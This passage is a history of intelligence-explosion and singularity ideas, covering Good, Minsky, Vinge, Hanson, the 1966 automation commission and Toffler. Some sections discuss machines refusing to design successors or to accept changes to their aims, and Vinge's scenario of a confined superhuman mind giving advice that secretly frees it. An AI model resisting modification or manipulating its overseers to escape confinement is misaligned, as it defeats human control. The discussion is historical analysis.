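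Good's premise that the machine could design better machines than people can is almost true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at design. But his definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", and no single person designs a computer. The work takes many specialists, with laboratories and factories to test what they propose. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still make slower progress than a whole industry. Good partly answered this in 1962 by pointing out that machines could exchange information much faster than committee members, who have to talk.

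The definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was excellent at designing computers and useless at poetry or politics would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but it could start the same process.

Chalmers spells out the reasoning that Good left implicit. If people designed the first machine, and it can design a better machine than any that people can, then it can design one better than itself. By similar reasoning, so can the next machine. The argument works for the first step if a better machine is possible. It works for later steps only if there are further improvements to find, which isn't always the case, since a chess player can't improve on perfect play.

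In 1962 Good took seriously the possibility of a ceiling on machines' abilities. They might be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages and writing uninspired music, but the hope of an explosion would then rest on specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but his only argument against it was the half-joking suggestion that artificially bred geniuses might find a way through.

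Good also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become too hard to organise and be "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. That might explain why genius sometimes goes with madness and why people are not more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, for example that geniuses are often treated badly when young and that a larger head would make people top-heavy. Head size would not limit a machine, but it would still have to coordinate its parts.

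Good's brain theory raises another difficulty. If the machine learns as a child does, its abilities depend on millions of connections that nobody chose. A machine taught "its own construction" would then learn how its parts work and how its teachers trained it, but not necessarily why it is clever or how to make a cleverer one. Good had noticed something similar, writing that people tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decisions. An ultraintelligent machine might well understand itself better than its builders do, but that is a further assumption.

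Alan Mayne, the anthology's associate editor, added an objection in brackets at the end of Good's chapter. He wrote that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, on which the book has a section of twenty pieces, three of them by Mayne. The example is weak, because a lack of results after decades of work may mean that there is nothing to find. But his general point is sound, since a disease that takes ten years to develop may need a ten-year trial, however clever the person or machine running it.

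Intractable problems would threaten the intelligence explosion if designing a more intelligent machine were one of them. The process would then stall at once, although the machines might still cure many diseases. Machines could go on improving one another if the obstacles were only in medicine or particle physics.

A machine that can design a better successor might not do so. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. In both 1962 and 1965, he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger or acquiring new equipment. A machine that cares only about its own survival should accept this, but one that wants to keep its present aims might still refuse, because a large enough change could alter them. Chalmers counts such reluctance, along with wars, disasters and deliberate bans, as a "defeater",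 something that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. He concludes only that machines far beyond human intelligence will arrive if no defeater intervenes, whereas Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Four years or for ever

If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. These add up to four years, so infinitely many redesigns would fit into that period. The shrinking doubling times of hyperbolic growth have a finite total in the same way.

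The saving can be smaller. If each redesign takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total approaches 2/(1 − *r*) years, so even a ten per cent saving each time fits infinitely many redesigns into twenty years. If *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit, though each redesign still finishes on a definite date. There are also intermediate cases, and the table shows how many redesigns are finished by each date.

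| Time for successive redesigns | In 4 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years | infinitely many | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| The same, plus one month of testing each time | 3 | 72 | 192 |
| 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ … years | 3 | 82 | 12,366 |
| 2 years every time | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 … years | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the third row, each redesign is quicker than the last, but the times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. The second row is perhaps the most realistic of the fast cases, since a new machine has to be built and tested. Adding a fixed month to each redesign rules out infinitely many redesigns in a finite time, and the rate levels off at a little under twelve a year.

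Chalmers describes a process that could produce the first row. Suppose that every two years of work, as the machine experiences time, yield a successor that is twice as fast and ten per cent more intelligent. The first successor does its two years of work in one calendar year, the next does the same in six months, and speed and intelligence become infinite after four years. Chalmers traces this argument from speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and adds that physical limits would stop the process before that point. Good had the main premise in 1962, when he expected components a million times faster than neurons, but he used it only to lower his cost estimate, not to estimate how long a redesign would take.

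The example assumes that every redesign needs the same amount of work. The time for a redesign is the work it needs divided by the designer's speed. If the machines double in speed but each redesign needs twice as much work as the last, every redesign takes two years, as in the fourth row. If the work grows faster than that, the intervals lengthen. Such growth is plausible, because Bloom and his colleagues estimate that chip companies needed ever more researchers to keep density doubling.

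The size of each improvement matters as well as its timing. If every redesign adds ten per cent to some measure of intelligence, ten redesigns multiply it by 2.6, and the 192 in the second row multiply it by nearly ninety million. But if the first adds ten per cent, the second five, the third two and a half and so on, infinitely many redesigns add only 21 per cent in all, so completing them within four years would not leave anyone far behind.

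Good's words fit several of these cases. His definition of "explosive" compares the new rate of progress with past rates in science, so very fast progress at a steady rate would satisfy it. "Giant strides every month" also describes a rate but not an increase in it. In 1959 he expected a very short transition once machines reached the critical size, which suggests one of the upper rows, but in 1965 he thought a reluctant machine could "gradually" improve itself out of all recognition. None of the three texts gives a time for a second redesign.

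The explosion metaphor leaves open whether intelligence would grow toward infinity. In an atomic bomb, each generation of fissions takes roughly as long as the one before and releases more neutrons, so growth is exponential, with a very short doubling time, until the material blows itself apart. An intelligence explosion that followed this pattern could transform the world within a few years without any quantity growing toward infinity. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later wrote at length on Good's paragraph, restated the issue as how fast a mind's abilities grow when it uses them to improve itself, and called it an open problem.

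### Minsky in 1966

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a similar forecast in September 1966, which is reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky thought a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet these conditions. He considered existing programs "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had devised programs that could really improve themselves, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

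The two forecasts are not independent. Good thanked Minsky as an editorial consultant to the 1962 anthology, which Good and Mayne had been planning as a periodical when Minsky suggested making it a book. But Good's forecast starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being, whereas Minsky's machine needs only a working model of itself and a way to tell better from worse. A program of quite modest general ability might meet those requirements, so on Minsky's account self-improvement could begin before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine, and might produce one.

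Minsky's conditions are also easier to test than Good's claim, which can't be tested until somebody has built the machine. A researcher can give a program a simpler program to improve, check the result, and then try one closer to its own complexity. Minsky's sentence about existing programs is in effect a report on how far such work had progressed.

Recognising an improvement may be the harder of the two conditions. In 1959 Good had asked how a machine could know that it had found a better way of classifying what it saw. He suggested a formula for points that fall into clusters, but for more general cases he fell back on a preference for simple hypotheses. Judging a whole mind is harder than judging a classification. If a successor has to go through something like a childhood before anyone can tell how clever it is, every redesign includes that childhood, which may not get shorter as quickly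 as the design work does.

Minsky gave no timetable in this passage, and his "rapid" is no more exact than Good's "explosion". He was less reassuring than Good about what would follow. Good wanted the machine to explain how to keep it under control, but Minsky left open whether people could retain "some sort of control", or would even want to. He thought that either way, the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for.

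## Vernor Vinge's first stories and the limit of prediction

Unlike Good and Minsky, who wrote about superhuman minds as researchers, Vernor Vinge came to the subject as a student trying to sell a story. In 1962, during his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee, which he had included only for a preliminary experiment. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and saved the human hero for later.

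John W. Campbell, who had also published Stine's essay, bought the story for *Analog*, where it appeared in March 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge had already published another story, "Apartness", in the British magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. The remarks people now quote about "Bookworm, Run!" date from the 1980s or later, so the story is a better guide to what Vinge thought in the 1960s.

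### The chimpanzee who copied the archive

The story is set in 1984. Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee, lives in a secret maze of tunnels under Michigan, and his brain works together with an optical computer elsewhere in the maze. Scientists used the US government's central archive to program this computer and then forgot to disconnect the two. Norman finds the connection. He would rather read science fiction than study, so he copies the whole archive within six weeks, including the Library of Congress and every military secret. The archive holds about 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit on a handful of today's hard disks.

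The link gives Norman an enormous memory. If he wonders about the make of a car, the answer comes to him within a tenth of a second. He also learns faster, since he can pick the clearest explanation from many textbooks. William Dunbar, the mathematician in charge, guesses that Norman could go from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours. Most worryingly for his keepers, Norman begins to draw conclusions that nobody else has drawn. Hiding on a rooftop, he thinks over what he knows about the Soviet leaders and decides that their apparently hopeless spy network must be a front, a possibility American intelligence had missed.

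In other ways the chimpanzee thinks like a child of about nine. He takes his plans from adventure novels, and he hitchhikes without realising that a talking chimpanzee will attract attention. The army catches him largely by luck, when he strays about fifteen miles from his computer and the signal delay scrambles his thoughts. This limit is a plot convenience, because light covers fifteen miles in less than a tenth of a millisecond, much faster than a neuron can fire.

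At first General Alvin Pederson, who commands the tunnels, fears for his secrets, some of which could kill almost everyone on Earth. By the end he is more afraid of what would happen if Dunbar linked a human to such a computer. He says people could beat the linked person only by accident, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". If that person were even slightly unstable, the human race might face death or domestication. Pederson resolves to stop the project. Then he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders plans to use the method on himself. He decides that nobody can really suppress an invention, and that the United States will have to go first.

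The story includes a second invention, a cheap fusion pack that has bankrupted the power companies, caused a worldwide depression and brought the Soviet Union close to collapse. These are severe second-order effects of the kind Stine wanted science fiction to explore, but the characters understand them. Drinkers in a run-down bar argue about the government's economic policy, and Norman jumps onto the counter to defend it. Pederson thinks Dunbar's invention is different in kind because it brings "an increased capability for invention", and he expects the world to become "unimaginably different" soon.

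Vinge therefore had several parts of his later argument in the 1960s, including the feedback from intelligence to invention, the arms race and the idea that people cannot outthink a greater mind. The story does not use the word "singularity", and no character says that forecasting will become impossible. Pederson himself forecasts that disaster is certain if a Soviet dictator gets the invention first and probable if the Americans do.

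### Campbell's letter and the abyss

Vinge never wrote the story about the human hero. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge quotes only this opening, not any reasons Campbell may have given. He doesn't date the letter, but it was written no later than 1971, when Campbell died.

Vinge drew the partly practical lesson that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them in disguise or as children. Norman is a child, which is why readers can follow his thoughts. Vinge's later novels use similar devices. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers from the past reach an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics vary across the galaxy, and godlike minds can exist only at its outer edge.

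Vinge later wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". This comment first appeared in a 1987 collection, about twenty-five years after he wrote the story, and he explained the abyss there in nearly the same words he had used in a 1983 magazine column. Given how the story ends, he may well have felt something similar in the 1960s. But Pederson is thinking about one invention, whereas the comment describes a problem that every writer meets when trying to portray minds greater than ours.

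Vinge later said that his outlook in the 1960s came from ideas others had spread, and he named Good, J. C. R. Licklider and W. Ross Ashby among them. Licklider, an American psychologist, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960, and Ashby, a British cyberneticist, had written about amplifying intelligence in the 1950s. Dunbar's phrase "human-computer symbiosis" is very close to Licklider's title.

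Vinge did not name Stine. He may well have read Stine's 1961 essay, since "Bookworm, Run!" takes its fusion pack from a Randall Garrett story that Campbell had published in 1960, but there is no evidence that the essay influenced him. When Vinge listed his sources in 1993, he cited Stine only for a 1980 article about getting along with extraterrestrials.

Vinge kept trying to write about superior minds. *Grimm's World* (1969) is about a woman whose unprecedented intelligence makes her a misfit on a primitive planet. In his story "The Accomplice" (1967), somebody steals time on a large computer to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. Vinge forecast computer animation remarkably well, and he only had to imagine what ordinary people would do with much better machines.

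### Anderson, Alfvén and other writers of the decade

Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" appeared in the March 1962 issue of *If*. In a talk on the singularity, Vinge (2005) called it the earliest story he knew of in which linking a mind to a computer raises intelligence. In 1962, though, Vinge thought he might be the first person to write about such a link. If he remembers this correctly, he had not read Anderson's story at the time, and the two writers probably reached the idea separately within about a year.

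The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) under the name Olof Johannesson. It is a mock history, told from the distant future, of how computers came to run society. Anderson and Vinge had imagined people or animals who became cleverer by joining with machines, but in Alfvén's book the machines themselves take over, so Vinge lists it in his talk under artificial intelligence, next to Good's 1965 paper. The mock-history form also avoids Campbell's objection, because a historian can record what the computers did without showing how they reached their decisions.

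Vinge's 1993 essay draws on two more works from the 1960s. Frank Herbert's *Dune*, serialized in *Analog*, has a law against building machines in the likeness of the human mind. Vinge thought such laws would only ensure that somebody else built the machines first, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. Pederson had reasoned the same way about the Soviet dog. Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) gave Vinge the most chilling picture he had seen of a mind that lives for thousands of years without growing, until it resembles a repeating tape loop.

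### From a writer's problem to an opaque wall

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes an interview in which Vinge told the magazine *Locus* that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He argued on the panel that things would be very different very soon after a machine equalled human intelligence. The result would be "in some sense unknowable", because people would no longer supply the creative impetus.

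Vinge developed this idea in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed the idea already troubled some science fiction writers, because it ruled out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress, so that the world stayed intelligible.

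Vinge first met the problem in the 1960s, through a character he could not write. In 1983 he presented that difficulty as a symptom of something about to happen to everyone, and he did the same in his 1993 essay. There he supposed that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the effect, as "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could place godlike beings millions of years ahead, but in Vinge's view even careful extrapolation now led to an unknowable near future.

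The comparison with a black hole is loose. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that at the singularity inside a black hole, "our ability to predict the future would break down". But an astronomer outside the hole can work out how it will affect passing stars from its mass, spin and charge alone. In his 2005 talk, Vinge explained more plainly that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and the rules change profoundly, and that nothing there has to become infinite. His technological singularity is therefore quite different from the finite-time singularity in von Foerster's equation.

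The 1993 essay names four ways in which technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

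Vinge began with the link between people and computers in 1962. In 1993 he still thought that amplifying human intelligence through this link would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings. He had also hoped it would be safer, but became unsure. One reader of his draft warned that intelligence amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". The warning resembles Pederson's question to Dunbar about who should receive godhood first.

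The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, so Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement. Charles Platt, another science fiction writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used his curve more carefully than Stine did. Stine took his date from the point where a curve went to infinity, while Vinge asked when computing power would pass that of the human brain's hardware. His window is close to that of most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, who had expected this between 2002 and 2032. But he also expected the software to take longer and to need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain, which leaves little time to develop it by the early end of his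 range. He thought that if nobody learned to manage the complexity of such software, hardware would level off and progress might end, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

In this forecast, Vinge treated the speed of progress as evidence for the date and expected greater minds to make progress much faster. But he saw superhuman intellect, not speed, as the essence of the singularity, so he preferred to compare it with the rise of human beings among the animals rather than with fire or the printing press.

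Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". If not, thinking faster and thinking better are separate improvements. He called a human mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a higher kind "strong superhumanity". He believed most speculation about superhuman minds dealt only with the weak form, and that the strong form was the better guide to what lay beyond the limit of prediction.

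### The prediction limit as an argument

Vinge never set out his reasoning formally, but it seems to need these steps:

1. People will create minds greater than their own.
2. Those minds will then do most of the inventing and deciding that shapes events.
3. To foresee what a mind will do, a forecaster has to be able to follow its reasoning.
4. A lesser mind cannot follow the reasoning of a greater one.
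5. So people cannot foresee events once greater minds exist.

The first two steps come from arguments like Good's. The new claim is that foresight depends on following the reasoning, and chess is a counterexample. Yudkowsky has pointed out that anyone who could predict exactly where a chess computer would move could play as well as the computer by making the same moves. A weak player therefore cannot predict the computer's moves, but can still be very confident that it will win.

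This confidence grows with the gap in ability. Under the rating system that chess federations use, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent, 400 points gives 91 per cent and 800 points gives 99 per cent. As the gap widens, the result gets easier to predict even though the moves get harder to anticipate. Pederson reasons similarly in "Bookworm, Run!" when he predicts that ordinary people would lose to an amplified human being because he cannot say what such a person would do.

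Vinge made a forecast of this kind himself. To argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner. He was sure the prisoner would eventually think of helpful advice that would also happen to free them, though he did not say what the advice would be.

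But chess has fixed rules, and everyone knows that both players want to win. Vinge's prisoner is also only weakly superhuman, a person with more time, whose wish for freedom readers share. A forecaster might know only that a strongly superhuman mind would get what it wanted. Without knowing what that was, the forecaster could say very little about whether people would prosper or die out. If the mind's builders had given it lasting goals and understood them, they could predict a good deal about the outcome. Vinge doubted that they could do this safely. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

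Physical limits are more dependable. However clever a mind is, it cannot send a message faster than light or run a computer without using energy and getting rid of the waste heat. Forecasters can use these limits to rule out some futures, but a great many others remain possible because the limits are far above anything people have reached.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about Vinge's idea on a mailing list for people interested in advanced technology. The economist Robin Hanson had already invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them, as Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

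Hal Finney, one of the participants, took up the popular comparison of a human facing a superhuman mind to an insect facing a human. He observed that insects do predict people in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from collectors, and lice and cockroaches have lived off humans very successfully. People might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own.

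This is a good point, but Finney chose species that have done well. Passenger pigeons gathered in flocks too large for ordinary predators to make much difference. The habit worked until the nineteenth century, when hunters used the telegraph to find the flocks and railways to ship the birds to market. The species was extinct by 1914. A crude rule may predict a greater mind's behaviour for a long time and then fail suddenly when that mind finds a new way to act.

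Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might give some of these simple conclusions. If many superhuman minds compete for energy and materials, those that are good at acquiring them should become more common, whatever else they think about. In a comment that Hanson quotes, Vinge praised the "spectacular insights" in Hanson's later article on the economics of a singularity, but added that its latter part necessarily became weird. The argument from selection also requires competitors. Good had hoped that there would eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, and nobody could use selection among rivals to predict how that machine would behave.

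### Writing a mind and forecasting its effects

Campbell's letter is weaker evidence for an opaque wall than Vinge took it to be, because a novelist must supply details that a forecaster can leave out. A novelist has to write a superhuman character's actual words, plans and jokes, so the character can seem only as clever as the author can manage. A forecaster can say that disease will become rarer or that wages will fall without giving the reasoning that leads there.

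Novelists can also partly depict a faster mind, though not a better one, by spending months on a puzzle that the hero solves in seconds. Vinge's advice to keep such characters offstage assumes that readers can still understand how they affect the world around them.

Prediction can fail even without greater minds. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that people cannot predict the future growth of their own knowledge, since anyone who could fully state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. That is why an expert in 1930 could not foresee nuclear fission. If the prediction limit meant only that people cannot describe future inventions in detail, it would have applied throughout history.

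Vinge's answer to this, the best part of his case, was that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. An educated person of Twain's time who failed to predict television could still have understood it after an afternoon's explanation, whereas nobody can explain it to a dog even now. On this view, the important limit is on understanding, and it would remain after the surprise had worn off. Past inventions would be no guide to that limit, because they all came from human minds and other people could learn how they worked.

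Vinge stated this limit on prediction more strongly at some times than at others. In 1995 *Wired* quoted him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in a passage that Elon University has collected. By 1998 he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also admitted that he had no business speculating about what came after, but enjoyed it. In his 2005 talk he called the future beyond the singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

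In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he had little objection to the milder wording. Nine days later he was less satisfied, because Vinge seemed to him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had firm opinions about dates and speed, but Hanson did not see these as part of the concept.

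The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the milder claim has more content than Hanson allowed. It implies that greater minds will produce things that work but that no group of people can understand, however long they study them. Damien Sullivan, writing in the same discussion, thought this had more or less happened already, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and companies routinely make things beyond any one mind. But every part of a 747 has an engineer who understands it, and these engineers can explain the parts to one another. A device would support Vinge's claim only if people could not understand it even by pooling their knowledge in this way.

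## The social effects of rapid change: Toffler and the 1966 automation commission

Stine wanted science fiction writers to predict how new inventions would affect jobs, families and laws. By the mid-1960s, people with no interest in science fiction were asking similar questions about machines already on sale. Some feared that automation would leave most Americans without an income, and others feared that the pace of change would make people ill.

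### The Triple Revolution

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, activists and engineers, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation". It dealt mostly with cybernation, the committee's word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

Most people depend on wages to buy what the economy produces. The committee argued that if machines did more and more of the work, the economy could produce more, but fewer people would earn the wages to buy it. It concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, whether or not anybody in it worked. The economist Robert Theobald, whose ideas shaped the memorandum, denied that this was just the next stage of 150 years of industrial change. He called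 it "something completely new" in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964).

Life's *Own The Machine* (1964) described the signatories as "far-out thinkers", though one of them, the chemist Linus Pauling, had won two Nobel prizes. Their worry about unemployment was common. The rate had been about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and each recovery since had left it higher than the one before. In August 1964 Congress set up a commission to find out whether technology was the cause.

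### What the commission measured

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Its members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, whose forecast for logic gates turned out to be far too low. The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two of the fourteen members, Howard Bowen and Robert Solow, were economists.

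The commission knew of no direct way to measure technological change, so it used output per man-hour. That measure also rises when workers are better educated or have more equipment, but a technological revolution large enough to upset the economy ought to show up in it.

Output per man-hour in private businesses and farms rose by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years up to 1945. From 1947 to 1965 it rose by 3.2 per cent a year, which cut the doubling time from 35 years to 22. The acceleration was real, but without farming the later rate was only 2.5 per cent, so more than half of the speed-up had little to do with computers or automatic factories. The earlier period also included the Depression, which lowered its average.

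Faster productivity growth need not raise unemployment. The commission explained that unemployment stays level if output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. It expected economy-wide productivity to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, while hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. Output would therefore have to grow by a little over 4 per cent a year. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

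The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and it blamed the government for letting demand grow too slowly. Unemployment fell from 5.1 per cent when Congress passed the law creating the commission to 4.0 per cent when the members finished their report. Nobody had slowed down automation in that time, but tax cuts and then the Vietnam War had increased spending, and employers had hired people to meet the demand.

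This was little comfort to people who had lost their jobs. An average of 3.9 million Americans were out of work in 1964, but more than 14 million were at some point during the year. The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but recommended a milder version of its remedy, in which the government would act as employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income.

The commission also asked how long discoveries took to reach the market. Frank Lynn studied twenty major innovations for it and found these average times, in years:

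| Period | From discovery to start of commercial development | From then to first product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Nearly all the time saved came before development began, because companies noticed the uses of a discovery much sooner. Their engineers still took almost as long as before to turn it into a product.

Even the shortening of the first stage is uncertain. In the same study, federally funded innovations took 19 years on average, while those funded by private industry took 31. The government funded far more research after the war, so the average could have fallen partly because more of the projects were federally funded, but twenty cases are too few to tell. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster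 than in the past.

The commission concluded that the pace of technological change had increased in recent decades and might increase further. But it wrote that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred", and it did not expect one in the next ten years. Reuther and four others said in a signed comment that the report lacked urgency. Haggerty joined a different comment, which described automation as a logical extension of 200 years of progress.

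A less noticed conclusion of the commission bears on whether events must outrun forecasts. If a major discovery takes about fourteen years to reach the market and another five to affect the economy, then anything that would matter by 1976 was already in development in 1966, where a forecaster could find it. The integrated circuit, for example, was already on sale, though predicting how people would use it was much harder than finding it.

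### Eight hundred lifetimes

The journalist Alvin Toffler used some of the same evidence to argue that the break had already come. His essay "The Future as a Way of Life", published in the magazine *Horizon* in 1965, introduced the term "future shock" by analogy with the culture shock that travellers feel abroad. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes a passage in which he asked readers to imagine an entire society, "including its weakest, least intelligent, and most traditional members", suddenly transported into a new world. Unlike travellers, these people could not go home. Toffler reused the sentence in his book five years later but changed "traditional" to "irrational".

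In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves. They had writing only in the last 70, large numbers of them saw a printed word only in the last six, and they had the electric motor only in the last two. Most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th lifetime.

This memorably shows how recent modern life is, but it is a poor measure of the pace of change. Toffler chose milestones that matter to modern readers, and such milestones are bound to cluster near the present. He also quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, born in 1910, who thought that almost as much had happened since his birth as before it. When something grows exponentially, about half of the total accumulated so far dates from the last doubling period. This is true at every date, so an observer in 1850 could have made Boulding's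 claim with as much justification.

Toffler's stronger evidence concerned the speed of innovation. He cited Lynn's twenty cases as evidence that the time from discovery to use had fallen by more than 60 per cent. He also cited Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who found that household appliances introduced before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight. But an appliance introduced in 1959 had existed for only eleven years when Toffler's book came out, so it could not have taken 34 years to peak. Products whose production was still rising slowly would either be missing from the later group or be recorded as having peaked too early.

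Toffler expected economic growth to make things worse. He wrote that the rich countries were doubling their output about every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking, so a person might see output grow 32-fold in a lifetime. If the American economy had doubled every fifteen years since 1970, it would now be about thirteen times as large, rather than roughly four and a half times.

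Some technologists doubted that daily life was changing quickly at the time. An essay from the AI researcher John McCarthy's files, preserved in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1971), distinguishes technical progress from changes in how people live. Nuclear power stations, for example, were a great technical advance, but households could not tell whether their electricity came from one. The essay argues that technology had changed daily life rather slowly for thirty years, and that the recent stress came from social and political upheaval, which slower technical progress would not cure.

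### Whether change makes people ill

Toffler believed that writers on change paid too much attention to its direction and too little to its speed. He defined future shock as the distress that follows when change overloads the body's ability to adapt and the mind's ability to decide. In his view, even welcome changes do harm if enough come at once.

His main evidence was a scale devised by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe at the University of Washington. They asked people in the United States and Japan how much adjustment various events required, and gave each event a score. The death of a husband or wife scored 100 points, a move to a new home 20 and a holiday 13. People whose scores for the past year added up to a high total were more often ill in the following year.

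In the best of these studies, Rahe and his Navy colleague Ransom Arthur made their prediction in advance. In 1967 they gave about 3,000 men on three cruisers questionnaires about changes in their lives before the ships went to sea, and checked the ships' medical records six months later. The 10 percent of men who reported the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent who reported the least.

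Later research confirmed a connection but found it modest. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, report that the correlation between life-change scores and later health or adjustment was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, which means the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the differences between people in these outcomes. One critic judged that 29 of the 42 events on the questionnaire, such as changes in sleeping habits, could be symptoms or results of an existing illness, so illness may have caused some of the events rather than the reverse. However, researchers still found the link when they counted only events outside a person's control.

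The more serious problem for Toffler is that the original scale added good and bad events together. Johnson and Sarason found that when the two were separated, unpleasant changes were associated with depression and anxiety, and pleasant ones were not. Irwin Sarason and others later found the same pattern for physical illness among students at the Navy Submarine School, a group much like the one Toffler had relied on. *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* (2015) adds that some of the most damaging events, such as betrayal by a partner, may not change a person's daily routine.

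Toffler cited one experiment that seemed to cover pleasant change. The Swedish doctor Lennart Levi showed films to female office workers and found that a comedy raised their stress hormones, as did a war film and a thriller. But the women enjoyed themselves, and the experiment showed only a rise in adrenalin over one evening, not illness.

Rahe and Arthur themselves became more cautious. In *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976), they called the early explanations "simplistic" and noted that about 30 per cent of people with very high scores had stayed well over the following year. They thought much depended on friends, upbringing and how people saw what had happened to them.

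Even a perfect scale would not be enough to support the argument, because it measures events in people's private lives, not the pace of technology. Medical advances, for example, have made the early death of a husband, wife or child much rarer. Toffler called Americans "the new nomads", but the share who move house in a given year has fallen from about a fifth in the 1960s to less than a tenth. Faster invention could still have harmed people in other ways, though a futurist's review of the idea in APF Compass, *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), argued that people had proved more resilient than Toffler expected.

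### The cotton picker and technology assessment

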